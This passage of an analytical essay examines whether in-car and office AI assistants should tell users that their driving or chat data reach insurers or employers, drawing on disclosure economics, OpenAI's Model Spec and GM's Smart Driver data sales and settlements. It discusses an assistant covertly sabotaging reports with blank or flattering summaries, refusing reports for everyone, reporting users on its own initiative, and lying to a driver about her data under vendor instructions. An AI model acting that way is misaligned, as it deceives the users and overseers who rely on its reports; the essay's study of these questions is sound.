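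The Consumer Federation of America (2021) notes that consumer advocates see the same opportunity to replace unfair pricing factors. They also worry that, unless regulators and the public can see how the programs work, telematics could bring new kinds of unfair pricing and invasions of privacy. A secret report does not meet that condition. Ben-Shahar thinks critics greatly exaggerate the dangers, but he is defending programs that drivers agree to join. The safety and fairness arguments therefore count against a general policy of refusing, but they give little support to reporting on someone who has never heard of the program.

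An assistant that refuses to report to the insurer should do so openly. If it sent a blank or flattering report instead, it would deceive the insurer to protect the driver. Refusing is also risky because a model that misunderstood one state's insurance law could withhold lawful reports for thousands of policies at once.

### Refusing for one driver and refusing for all

How much a refusal hurts the woman depends on what other drivers do. Peppet explains this with an effect economists call unraveling, in which once some people disclose favorable information about themselves, everyone else comes under pressure to do the same. The standard illustration is a seller with a sealed crate of oranges. The buyer knows the crate holds at most 100, cannot open it before paying, and can punish a lie later. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because silence would suggest fewer. A seller with 99 then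 has the same reason to speak, and so on down, until the buyer can infer that a silent seller's crate is almost empty.

Suppose five drivers' claims cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year. The insurer cannot tell the drivers apart, so it charges each the average, $800. It then offers to charge any driver who shares their driving records only what that driver's own claims cost.

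| Who starts sharing | Premium for those who stay silent |
|---|---|
| nobody | (400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 + 1,200) ÷ 5 = $800 |
| the $400 and $600 drivers | (800 + 1,000 + 1,200) ÷ 3 = $1,000 |
| the $800 driver | (1,000 + 1,200) ÷ 2 = $1,100 |
| the $1,000 driver | $1,200 |

The two safest drivers accept because they save $400 and $200. The $800 driver gains nothing at first, but after those two leave the pool, staying silent would cost her an extra $200 a year, so she shares too. The $1,000 driver follows for the same reason. The last driver pays $1,200 with or without sharing. The insurer collects $4,000 at every stage, so the $600 that the two safest drivers save comes entirely from the two riskiest.

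The example assumes that the insurer sets each premium equal to expected claims and treats not sharing as a sign of risk. It also assumes that the records are accurate and cannot be faked, and that drivers know their own risk, care only about money, can share at no cost, and do not drive differently once they share. If monitoring prevented accidents, the total would fall below $4,000 and even some of the riskier drivers might be better off.

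Small changes to these assumptions can stop the process early. If each driver would pay $150 a year to keep her record private, the first three still share their records, because each saves at least $200. The $1,000 driver would save only $100, so she stays silent, and the premium for her and the riskiest driver settles at $1,100.

Peppet describes other factors that slow unraveling. People may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them and makers of fattier dressing did not, perhaps because shoppers could not tell how fatty an unlabeled dressing was. Social norms can also discourage disclosure. When colleges made submitting SAT scores optional, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold theirs, even when the scores were reasonably good. Peppet doubts that such limits will protect drivers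 much, because insurers are good at inferring what silence means. Still, Ben-Shahar complained in 2023 that drivers had been slow to adopt usage-based insurance almost two decades after it appeared, so unraveling has been slower than the model implies.

Suppose the woman in the leased car is the $1,000 driver. If everyone else shares and her assistant alone refuses, the insurer assumes the worst and charges her $1,200, which is $200 a year more than if she had shared. If assistants refuse on behalf of all five drivers, the insurer can infer nothing from her silence and charges her $800, which saves her $200. If she is instead the $600 driver, she pays $600 more when her assistant refuses alone and $200 more when all of them refuse. Refusing for everyone thus helps risky drivers at the expense of safe ones, and Peppet acknowledges the objection that bad drivers have no right to a free ride.

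One person who refuses to share driving records doesn't change what insurers infer from a missing record, but a model developer might. The same model can run in millions of cars, and if it refused in all of them, an insurer could infer from a missing record only what kind of car the customer drives. That would give one company a power over insurance prices that normally belongs to a legislature. It might not work for long, since careful drivers could send their records through a phone app. Insurers would then grow suspicious of drivers who sent none, which would push those drivers to share theirs too.

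Peppet finds a similar weakness in laws that forbid people to ask for information or to disclose it. If employers can't ask about plans for children, applicants who plan to have none can volunteer the fact. If applicants are forbidden to say so, they may find another way to signal it. Laws against using the information are more effective, because they remove the reward for sharing it. A 2008 American law restricts health insurers' use of genetic information in this way, and California's rule on driving data works similarly. Such laws are hard to pass, partly because they block deals that both sides want.

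*Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review essay, criticizes the habit of treating privacy as a personal choice, "as though we are all islands". The five drivers support this criticism, since each one who shares raises the premium for the rest. If society wants to stop that, it needs a rule that covers everyone. An assistant that refuses for one driver without asking her mostly leaves her paying the higher premium.

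If every car sent its record to the insurer without the driver's knowledge, the process would be unnecessary. All five drivers would pay their own costs from the first day without having decided anything.

### Silent compliance

One argument for complying silently is that the woman is an adult who signed a lease naming the insurer. Contracts would be of little use if a party had to explain every clause again each time it took effect. The assistant is also only one of the components that produce the report, and nobody expects the brake sensor, the modem or the vendor's server to explain it. The vendor has put the explanation in the lease and the privacy menu, where lawyers can check the wording. A language model that paraphrases a contract while someone is driving may get it wrong.

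There are also good reasons to send some reports without warning the user. Cheon and colleagues study AI companies that, without being asked, notify the police about conversations the companies consider dangerous. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. Warning her first could have defeated the purpose of the report.

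Even so, Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish in advance their conditions for referring people to the police. None of the six major American companies they examined disclosed its specific thresholds or whether it tells users afterward. If companies should announce such a policy even where lives are at stake, a vendor that sends braking scores to an insurer can hardly claim a stronger need for secrecy.

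The notice in the lease is also weaker than it looks. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that notice and consent wrongly assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they make the contract. The woman cannot know at the dealership how the insurer will score a night shift she starts a year later, and her son never received the notice.

The argument that the assistant is only one component among several is stronger, at least until someone asks it a question. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice interfaces with older adults, describes how its researchers applied Nissenbaum's five parameters and debated how to categorize the voice assistant. If an assistant just sits in the same car as the telematics unit, its silence about the unit is not much worse than the radio's. But a driver can't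 ask the radio about her data. Once a vendor sells a component that answers questions about the car, drivers have reason to rely on the answers.

Suppose the woman asks, "Does anyone else see how I drive?" Her signature on the lease is no reason to withhold the answer. The vendor loses nothing if the assistant confirms what she already learned from the lease, and if she didn't learn it there, the notice failed.

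Once the driver asks, the vendor can no longer say that the assistant is only a component, because the reply comes from the assistant even if another unit sends the report. If the assistant has the information, it can tell her in one sentence that her insurer receives records of her speeding, hard braking and night trips under the lease. If the vendor has a legitimate reason to keep the details confidential, the assistant can decline to answer, but it cannot mislead her. The argument for silence at most excuses the assistant from raising the matter unprompted.

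For the employee, even that is doubtful. The driver's record builds up over months, so she can still change how she drives when she finds out about it. The employee's complaint enters the company's records as she types it, and she cannot take it back if she learns only afterward that other people can read the chat. The assistant would therefore have to tell her before she starts.

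## What published model rules tell an assistant to do

How an assistant answers the driver depends partly on what its model developer trained it to do when a vendor wants to keep something from a user. OpenAI publishes detailed rules on this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Other developers' rules may differ, which matters here because the GM cars described earlier run Google's Gemini and the Teslas run xAI's Grok.

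The rules below come from the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025, and has since revised. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 update dealt mainly with teenagers. The August 2026 update also covered teenagers, but it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may affect what a model should tell users about itself. Neither notice mentions a change to the rules on lying or confidentiality. OpenAI made a bigger revision on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values the document is now organized around: faithfulness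 to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, its customers direct their applications within them, and users rank below both.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". But his review concentrates on what looked new and important, and one of its headings is "Do Not Lie", so the wording of that rule may have changed. Anyone relying on a detail below should check it against the October 2026 text.

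The Model Spec is also a target that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as up to three months ahead of how current models behave. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

### The order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. It calls OpenAI's customer, usually the vendor, the "developer". The vendor's system prompt is therefore a "developer message", and "system message" refers only to messages from OpenAI.

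| Level | Who sets it | Example in the leased car |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec; nobody can override it | don't help anyone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in its own messages | operate within local law |
| Developer | mostly the vendor, in its system prompt | discuss only the car and the trip |
| User | the driver, plus some of OpenAI's defaults | don't lie |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as its weakest defaults | express uncertainty |

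The user level holds the driver's requests and the defaults that OpenAI supplies in case nobody says otherwise. A vendor or a user can override a user-level default only with an explicit instruction, but they can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing.

The insurer has no level of authority. By default, the model must treat quoted documents and database results as information and ignore any instructions in them. Suppose the assistant looks up the woman's lease and finds a clause requiring the vendor to keep the insurance program secret. The clause is information about the contract, but it doesn't bind the assistant. To have the assistant keep the program secret, the insurer must get the vendor to put an instruction in the system prompt.

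OpenAI gives vendors broad latitude because it expects those who impose "overly restrictive rules on end users" to lose business to competitors. That expectation is reasonable when users can see the restriction. But a driver can't switch vendors over a report she has never heard of, and even if she finds out about it, she is still bound by her lease. An employee doesn't choose the office software at all.

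### Honesty is a default that vendors can change

The rule "Do not lie" covers both false statements and lies of omission, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The model should also be forthright about its own knowledge, capabilities and actions, particularly anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Sending a weekly summary of someone's driving to the company that sets her premium seems both surprising and consequential.

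But the rule is at the user level, so an explicit instruction from the vendor overrides it. OpenAI gives the example of Fred, a bot that a company has built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company doesn't want its customers to know this, so it instructs Fred to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect lightly, if anyone asks. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, Fred replies that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI marks this reply as compliant.

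That reply is a small lie, because the model's instructions contain the answer. OpenAI says the model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", and adds that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies, which its customers accept.

Few customers will be worse off for not knowing which model runs a chatbot, but the driver's question is about her own data and could affect what she pays. Under the honesty rule, both cases depend on whether the vendor gave an explicit instruction, and there is no exception for lies that cost the user money.

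An instruction to keep drivers happy, or to present the car's connected services in a good light, does not permit the assistant to give a false answer. To get one, the vendor has to write the lie into its instructions, which at least leaves a record of who ordered it.

### Confidential information ranks above honesty

Another rule, "Do not reveal privileged information", is set at root level, so no vendor can remove it. It protects the vendor's system prompt, among other things. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to answer customers but doesn't hand it over.

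When secrecy and honesty collide, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a good answer
2. a refusal to answer
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission, meaning an outright false statement
5. revealing confidential information

A model should thus refuse to answer rather than lie, but it should lie if it would otherwise reveal a secret. OpenAI allows such lies only to protect information that someone has explicitly marked as confidential, not instructions that the model merely assumes are confidential.

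The examples involve a trivial instruction never to use the word "delve". In one, the vendor doesn't call the instruction secret, and a user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word. The model should simply say that it isn't, and OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as overcautious. In another, the instruction is "strictly confidential", and the model should decline when the user asks whether its instructions include the word. If the user keeps probing and finally demands a yes or no on whether the model has seen the text anywhere, the compliant reply is a false "no".

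That last reply is sensible because someone who can guess at a secret and watch for refusals can reconstruct it word by word. OpenAI says such exchanges are extremely unlikely in normal use, and its other example is a user trying to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, where few people would want a truthful answer. But the ranking doesn't depend on what the secret is, so a vendor that marks its insurance program as confidential gets the same protection, even though the secret concerns the person asking.

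### The driver's question under three system prompts

Suppose first that the vendor's prompt reads only, "You are this car's voice assistant. Help with navigation, music and questions about the vehicle." It contains nothing about reporting. When the woman asks, "Does anyone else see how I drive?", the honesty default applies in full, and the right reply depends on what the assistant can find out.

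If the assistant submits the weekly summary itself, it should tell her so. OpenAI considers facts about an assistant's tools generally fit to share, and sending the summary is one of the assistant's own actions. If it can look up the car's data-sharing settings, it should do that before answering. If it neither sends the summary nor has access to the settings, a second ranking applies, for questions the model is unsure about. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. Replying "No, only you" risks that worst outcome, so the assistant should say that it can't see where the data go and point her to her lease.

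It is less clear whether the assistant should raise the matter before she asks. The duty to be forthright covers the model's own actions, so it clearly applies to a report that the assistant sends. A separate telematics unit's reporting is not the assistant's action, so silence about the unit would break the rule only if the assistant were deliberately withholding something material. It is hard to say that an assistant playing music is deliberately withholding the terms of a lease. The employee has a stronger claim to be told, because the assistant is helping to write the complaint that the company can search.

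In the second prompt, the vendor adds, "This car reports speeding, hard braking and night trips to the driver's insurer. This information is strictly confidential." The assistant is then not allowed to tell her about the insurer. Refusal is next in the ranking, so the assistant should say that it can't discuss data sharing, which lets her know there is something to look into. Without the word "confidential", the assistant could have told her about the insurer, as in the first "delve" example, because she is asking about a fact, not for the text of the prompt.

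The refusal lets her know there is something to look into, which is also its weakness. OpenAI wants a refusal to reveal nothing about the secret. In its "delve" example, the refusal reveals nothing because the model would have declined whether or not the word was there. But if a car assistant says "no" in cars that report nothing, its refusal in a car that does report gives the secret away. When a straightforward answer or a refusal would expose protected information, OpenAI tells the model to answer as if it didn't know. The assistant would then claim to have no information about the insurer. If she insisted on a yes or no, the ranking would put a false "no" above the truth.

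OpenAI's Model Spec treats lying as a last resort, permitted when strictly necessary to protect information explicitly designated as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith. Either condition is enough, so the assistant could lie to an honest driver who asks an ordinary question if that were needed to protect confidential information. The lie would be unnecessary if the assistant declined to answer such questions in every car, but the Spec doesn't require the vendor to set it up that way.

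The third prompt reads, "If a driver asks whether anyone else receives driving data, say no." This goes further than Fred's instruction, which was only to plead ignorance. But OpenAI lets explicit instructions from a party that outranks the driver override all of "Do not lie", including the part about false statements. Unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it, the assistant should tell the driver "no".

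### What could stop the lie

Two rules that outrank the vendor's instructions might apply. The root rule against facilitating illicit behavior requires the model to refuse when "the user or developer" asks for help with it. A system-level rule adds that the model should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the vendor and the user are. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers about things that matter to them, and flatly denying a report that can raise someone's premium seems likely to violate it.

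If the assistant recognized the instruction as unlawful, it should normally ignore it, because an instruction that conflicts with a higher one doesn't apply. The honesty default would then apply again, and since the vendor in this example didn't mark the program as confidential, the assistant could tell the woman about the insurer.

The assistant probably wouldn't get that far. It can't tell from one line in a system prompt what the lease says, what the vendor told the driver at the dealership, or which state's law applies. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about someone's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Its examples of illicit behavior involve bombs and a threat to shoot someone, not misleading sales talk. The Fred example supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI has the model go along with hiding what a product is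 made of, even though that can also be unlawful deception in some circumstances.

The best reading is that the root rule stops the lie only when the prompt itself makes the illegality obvious. If the prompt said that the vendor was selling braking scores for pricing policies in California, where insurers may not use them, and ordered the assistant to deny it, the assistant should refuse. The rule probably won't stop the lie if the prompt only orders the assistant to say "no".

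The usage policies bind the vendor rather than the model. According to the Spec, some forms of intentional deception violate them, and OpenAI may act against the customer's account. That might deter a carmaker that depends on OpenAI's models, but the assistant would still answer "no" when the woman asks, and OpenAI could act only after finding out. OpenAI similarly says that violations such as spam and scams are hard to address through the model's behavior because they depend on how people use the output.

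In its "red-line principles", a set of promises about all uses of its models, OpenAI commits to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI and says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Telling every driver of a leased fleet a falsehood about their own data arguably manipulates them and undermines their autonomy. But these promises are in the Spec's overview, which OpenAI wrote primarily for human readers. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI says that this opening part is not a direct instruction to the model, although it should help resolve ambiguity. The promises could tip a close case, but an explicit order to say "no" leaves little ambiguity to resolve.

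OpenAI has a serious argument for this deference. A model usually can't see what safeguards exist outside the conversation. For example, the vendor may have explained the insurance program in an app the assistant doesn't know about. OpenAI also doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, since that would make the company a judge of morality for everyone who uses them.

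Neither reason applies well to the third prompt. If the vendor has already explained the program elsewhere, it gains nothing by having the assistant deny it. Whether an insurer receives the data is a factual question, so answering it doesn't require OpenAI's moral views. A narrow root-level rule would be enough. It would let a vendor have the assistant decline to discuss who receives the user's data, but would forbid the vendor from having the assistant deny a recipient it knows about. Vendors would keep nearly all their present freedom, including the ability to keep the insurer's name confidential. The rule would also have to prohibit the false "no" that the ranking allows under the second prompt, so OpenAI would need to exempt facts about the user's own data from its secrecy rule.

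### Promises that cover ChatGPT but not the car

OpenAI holds its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to a higher standard than vendors' products. In its own products, it promises users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behavior. It also promises that customization will never override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. "Do not lie" is above that level, so ChatGPT should not give the false "no" that a car assistant built on the same model could give.

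OpenAI encourages vendors and organizations that buy ChatGPT for their staff to follow these principles, but doesn't require it, on the grounds that they may not make sense in every case. OpenAI's promise to follow them covers an employee when she uses ChatGPT at home, but not when she uses her company's version.

The company points out that anyone can still get a transparent experience from its own consumer products. That helps someone who wants an unslanted answer about politics or medicine, but it doesn't help the driver much. ChatGPT on her phone could explain usage-based insurance and tell her which clause to look for, but it has no access to the car's settings or the vendor's contracts. The promise doesn't cover the car's own assistant, which is the one most likely to have the answer.

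### Reports that nobody ordered, and orders to report

In the cases so far, the vendor wanted a report and the question was whether the driver would be told. An assistant might also report people on its own initiative. An office assistant could email the security department after reading what looks like a plan to leak trade secrets, and a car assistant could call the police about a driver who sounds drunk.

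OpenAI's root-level rules let the model pursue only goals that its instructions entail, and forbid it from adopting the goal of enforcing laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. The employee therefore shouldn't have to worry that the assistant will decide on its own to send her draft to her manager. The ban also protects the vendor, because an assistant that discovered an unlawful insurance scheme could not report it to a regulator unless someone had instructed it to. Answering the driver's question truthfully is different because she asked, and the honesty default already calls for an answer.

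The ban applies to the model, not to OpenAI. The company automatically monitors use of its models and, after human review, may refer cases to the police when there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The ban also doesn't cover a report the vendor has ordered, since the model is then following an instruction, not pursuing its own goal.

Under the Spec, the assistant generally could not refuse the vendor's order to send the report, because a model should refuse only when the chain of command requires it. A possible exception is the root rule on privileged information, which also protects private content that users have given the model and tells the model not to share private data without explicit authorization. The rule doesn't specify whose authorization counts. If the vendor's is enough, its order also counts as authorization, and the rule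 gives the driver very little protection. If the driver's is required, a signed lease that names the insurer might be enough, but her son has not authorized anything.

The surrounding rules somewhat favor the driver. Before sending sensitive data through a tool, the model should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether sharing the data fits the agreed scope of its task or the user's intent. When it is unsure how sensitive the data are or whether it can trust the tool, it should ask the user for authorization or not use the tool. An assistant that drafts weekly reports could follow this rule by asking whoever is driving before it includes a trip. These rules don't cover a telematics unit that sends the data without the assistant.

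The assistant may not quietly sabotage the report. "Do not lie" protects third parties as well as users, so a blank or flattering summary would break the rule unless someone had ordered it. OpenAI also forbids a model to step outside its agreed scope, even when that seems to serve the user. If the assistant won't send the record of the son's trip, it must make the omission visible to the vendor.

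## Cases in which cars and medical devices reported to insurers

General Motors spent about eight years collecting and selling the kind of record described in the hypothetical woman's car lease. Its Smart Driver program logged hard braking, speeding and late-night trips, and the records reached insurers through data brokers. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints by government lawyers. GM settled with California and with a coalition of 36 attorneys general without admitting liability, so the details below are allegations that no court has tested at trial.

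### What GM recorded and who bought it

GM's OnStar service works through a unit built into the car. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, dated January 13, 2026, describes two programs that GM ran on that unit.

One GM program started with the ignition and sent the company the car's position, speed and heading every three seconds. GM's contracts called for coordinates precise to about 4.5 inches. GM first ran the program on about 500,000 cars for its own purposes, then expanded it to about nine million because its contract with one buyer required it. The data from one car were detailed enough to follow it around a hospital parking garage.

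The other program ran only on cars whose drivers GM had enrolled in Smart Driver. It logged each hard stop and hard acceleration, each time the car passed 80 mph, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. It sent the log to GM when the driver switched off the ignition. The Maryland Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) adds hard cornering and late-night driving to the list.

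| Buyer | Contract | What GM supplied | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 2016 to 2024 | names, addresses, mileage, speeding, hard braking and acceleration | driver reports for insurers |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | 2019 to 2024 | similar records, plus seat belt use and precise locations | driver reports for insurers |
| Wejo, then Jacobs Engineering | from 2018 | location every three seconds, plus driving events | road planning, advertising, choosing store sites |

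The dates in the table come from the FTC. Maryland puts the first sales to Verisk in 2015, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM started selling to both brokers in 2020.

Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations. LexisNexis received them, including where each driver parked, but did not use them in its driver ratings. When California asked why GM had treated the two brokers differently, GM said only that the contracts required it.

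California estimates that GM made about $20 million nationwide from these sales, and Maryland says it made more. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so California's estimate comes to about $2 per driver.

### How GM signed drivers up

Most drivers enrolled at the dealership, by going through three screens.

The first screen presented OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement. GM warned customers who tried to decline that it would switch off "all services", including crash response, emergency help and vehicle diagnostics. The FTC objects that GM didn't explain what else "all services" covered. Few people who have just bought a car would give up crash response over a privacy statement.

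The second screen offered Smart Driver together with alerts about low tire pressure, oil changes and theft. Customers could decline both, but they could not take the alerts without Smart Driver. GM described Smart Driver on this screen as a source of insights into the customer's own driving and did not mention selling the data. The third screen summarized the customer's choices, and customers could take home a printout of it. It listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver.

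The FTC also alleges that GM told dealers to present Smart Driver as one of several notifications about the car's health. Drivers suing GM in a class action allege that GM penalized dealers who failed to activate OnStar, and that some dealers clicked through the screens without asking the customer. One customer who found out later told GM, "[h]ad I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it."

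### The "anonymous" discount program and the denials

GM offered Smart Driver customers another program, Insurance Discount Eligibility. According to Maryland, GM told them that it would share anonymous driving data with participating insurers to see whether a driver qualified for a discount. Drivers who qualified could then choose to identify themselves and claim it. Maryland alleges that GM was meanwhile selling identifiable records of everyone in Smart Driver, including people who had not joined the discount program. The offer may have misled drivers more than saying nothing would have, because those who declined it had good reason to think that insurers would get no data about them.

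California also alleges that GM, in the privacy notice required by state law, told Californians outright that it had not sold data about their behavior or location to anyone. In late 2023 the state's privacy agency asked GM to describe how it disclosed driving data. GM mentioned emergency responders and third parties that customers had chosen, but not Verisk or LexisNexis. The agency had asked much the same question as the woman in the leased car, and it got an incomplete answer even though it had legal powers.

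Many drivers learned of the sales from their insurers. An insurer that raised a premium or canceled a policy because of a broker's report had to notify the customer, who could then ask for a copy. The reports typically covered six months of driving, and LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Some customers found hundreds of entries. One complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

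The New York Times reported the sales on March 11, 2024. GM ended its agreements with both brokers that month and closed Smart Driver in June. The FTC alleges that GM kept sending driving events to Jacobs until April 5 and did not mention this when it announced the end of the program.

### How an honest assistant could have misinformed drivers

*GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026), citing Oregon's complaint, reports that GM told 370,000 drivers enrolled in Smart Driver that they weren't. Maryland's complaint cites an April 2024 New York Times article reporting that GM's app showed some enrolled customers as not enrolled, apparently because of a glitch. If the 370,000 and the 10.3 million enrolled drivers are both national figures, GM misinformed about one in 28 enrolled drivers.

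Suppose those cars had an assistant that could look up the same enrollment record. A driver asks, "Does anyone else see how I drive?" The assistant checks the record, as it should, and replies that she isn't enrolled in Smart Driver, so her driving data stay with GM. Everything the assistant can see supports that answer, so it hasn't lied. The mistake wouldn't violate OpenAI's honesty rules either, since they concern what the model knows. But the driver would probably stop looking, and she would have been better off with an assistant that had no access to the record and told her to check for herself.

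GM would still be responsible for the answer even if the assistant had repeated GM's records faithfully, because under American consumer protection law a company can deceive its customers without intending to.

A correct enrollment record could have misled drivers too. The program that sent locations every three seconds apparently did not depend on Smart Driver, and its data included the car's speed. Many drivers could therefore have been told correctly that they weren't enrolled in Smart Driver while GM was selling their trips to Wejo.

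The assistant would do better to consult a log of what the car has sent and to whom, because an enrollment record shows only what GM has on file about the customer's choices. If it has only the enrollment record, it can say, "GM lists you as not enrolled, but I can't see what the car transmits." It can also suggest a check that doesn't depend on GM, which is to request the driver's reports from LexisNexis and Verisk. The Los Angeles County District Attorney tells drivers they have the right to do this. A report full of braking events would show that the enrollment record was wrong, though an empty report wouldn't rule out other buyers.

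### GM's defense

GM maintains that its customers agreed to the sharing. CBT News reports that in March 2024 the company said it shared limited data with insurers through a third party only after the customer had consented three times, that OnStar was optional, and that customers could leave at any time. The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026) describes GM making the same argument in court, based on its user terms and privacy statement.

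In its privacy statement, GM did say that it might share data with third parties, such as usage-based insurers, if customers had "elected to receive a service" from them or authorized them to request the data. The FTC argues that a reasonable reader would expect GM to ask again before any insurer received her data. That seems right, and it makes the statement weak evidence of consent, since reading it would have made a driver more confident that insurers were not getting her record.

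### The FTC order and the state settlements

The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and made the order final a year later. For five years GM may not give drivers' location or behavior data to consumer reporting agencies, companies such as Verisk and LexisNexis that compile reports on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years GM must get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency responders. GM must also let all American customers request a copy of their data, ask for it to be deleted and opt out of most collection.

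In replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) adds that GM must ask for consent separately for each unrelated feature, which rules out the bundled second screen. GM must also keep a public web page naming the third parties that receive driving data. An assistant in a GM car could use that page to name the current recipients, even if it couldn't tell which of them had received a particular driver's records.

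GM settled with California on May 8, 2026, agreeing to pay $12.75 million, which the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls the largest penalty under the state's privacy act so far. No Californian's premium seems to have risen, because state law bars insurers from pricing policies on driving data and California insurers had not ordered the reports. The state still treated the secret sale of the data as a violation in itself.

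The largest settlement followed on October 29, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia. Oregon will receive more than $10.4 million, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*. *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) reports that the settlement again requires GM to get express consent before collecting or disclosing driving and location data. GM's spokesperson told Reuters that the company was committed to being clear about what it uses and what choices customers have, as reported in Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026).

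The two state settlements total more than eleven times what GM reportedly earned from the brokers. In *GM warns of unlimited litigation threat for selling private customer data*, phoebewallhoward reports that GM's annual report for 2025 had already put the company's costs from Smart Driver investigations and lawsuits at $500 million. A vendor that expected consequences on this scale would not hide such a program to earn $2 a driver. But GM sold the data for years before the New York Times exposed it, and a vendor that expects to avoid discovery may still take the risk.

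### Why drivers may still send their own data to insurers

Two trade groups, one for property and casualty insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would hurt drivers who want discounts, limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The data industry's group added that the FTC's allegations did not support a ban and that the ban would intrude on states' authority over insurance.

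The FTC kept the ban on the grounds that GM had misrepresented what the data were for and who would get them. It also replied that drivers can still claim a discount by sending their records directly to their insurers through a phone app or a device in the car.

The FTC objected that drivers of GM cars didn't know insurers were getting their data. A driver who installs her insurer's app to earn a discount does know, and she chooses the recipient and can delete the app. The order therefore restricts GM but leaves her free to make that bargain, which fits the earlier argument against having an assistant refuse every report.

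The insurers reasonably argue that the ban could push drivers toward the biggest firms, because a large insurer can afford to build its own app while a small one may depend on a broker for driving data. This is a real drawback, but the ban lasts only five years and covers only GM's data. After that, GM may supply consumer reporting agencies again if the driver expressly agrees.

The order would not forbid a report like the one in the woman's lease if GM sent it directly to the insurer and she had expressly agreed. A clause deep in the lease would probably not count as express consent.

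### The private class action

None of the $220 million is compensation for drivers, according to Michigan's announcement of the settlement. Any compensation would have to come from cases such as *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection*, a federal lawsuit in Georgia that combines claims from across the country. The proposed class includes up to 16 million drivers, according to Law360's page on the case.

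On April 22, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2026) let most of the claims continue. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling shows which claims would be valid if the plaintiffs proved their facts.

The most unusual claim is that GM wiretapped its customers. The Federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting an electronic communication unless the interceptor is a party to it or has a party's consent. GM argued that driving a car doesn't communicate anything to anyone. Judge Thomas Thrash disagreed, reasoning that drivers use the car's systems to get information about their own driving and so communicate with those systems. Whether GM was a party and whether drivers validly consented will depend on evidence the two sides have yet to exchange.

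The act exempts tracking devices, so GM can rely on that exemption for location data. If the ruling stands, the act will protect a record of hard braking better than a record of everywhere the driver went. It might also give little protection to conversations with an assistant. A driver who speaks to the assistant intends her words to reach it, so the company running it has a better claim to be a party to the conversation.

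The breach of contract claim also survived. GM's privacy statement allowed it to collect some driving data, but the judge thought detailed, real-time records of braking and acceleration could go beyond what customers had authorized. He dismissed the trespass claim because GM had not damaged or interfered with the cars and Georgia's trespass law does not protect information. LexisNexis and Verisk must face claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026).

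### Texas's suits against GM and Arity

Some states sued GM on their own, starting with Texas in August 2024. CBT News' *Texas AG sues GM for allegedly selling driver data without consent* reports the state's allegation that convoluted disclosures led customers to agree to the sale of their driving data without realizing it. GM replied that it was reviewing the complaint and shared the state's interest in protecting privacy. Arkansas later sought $10,000 per violation for more than 100,000 residents. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Sues General Motors for Illegal Business Practices* (February 2026) announced a fraud suit.

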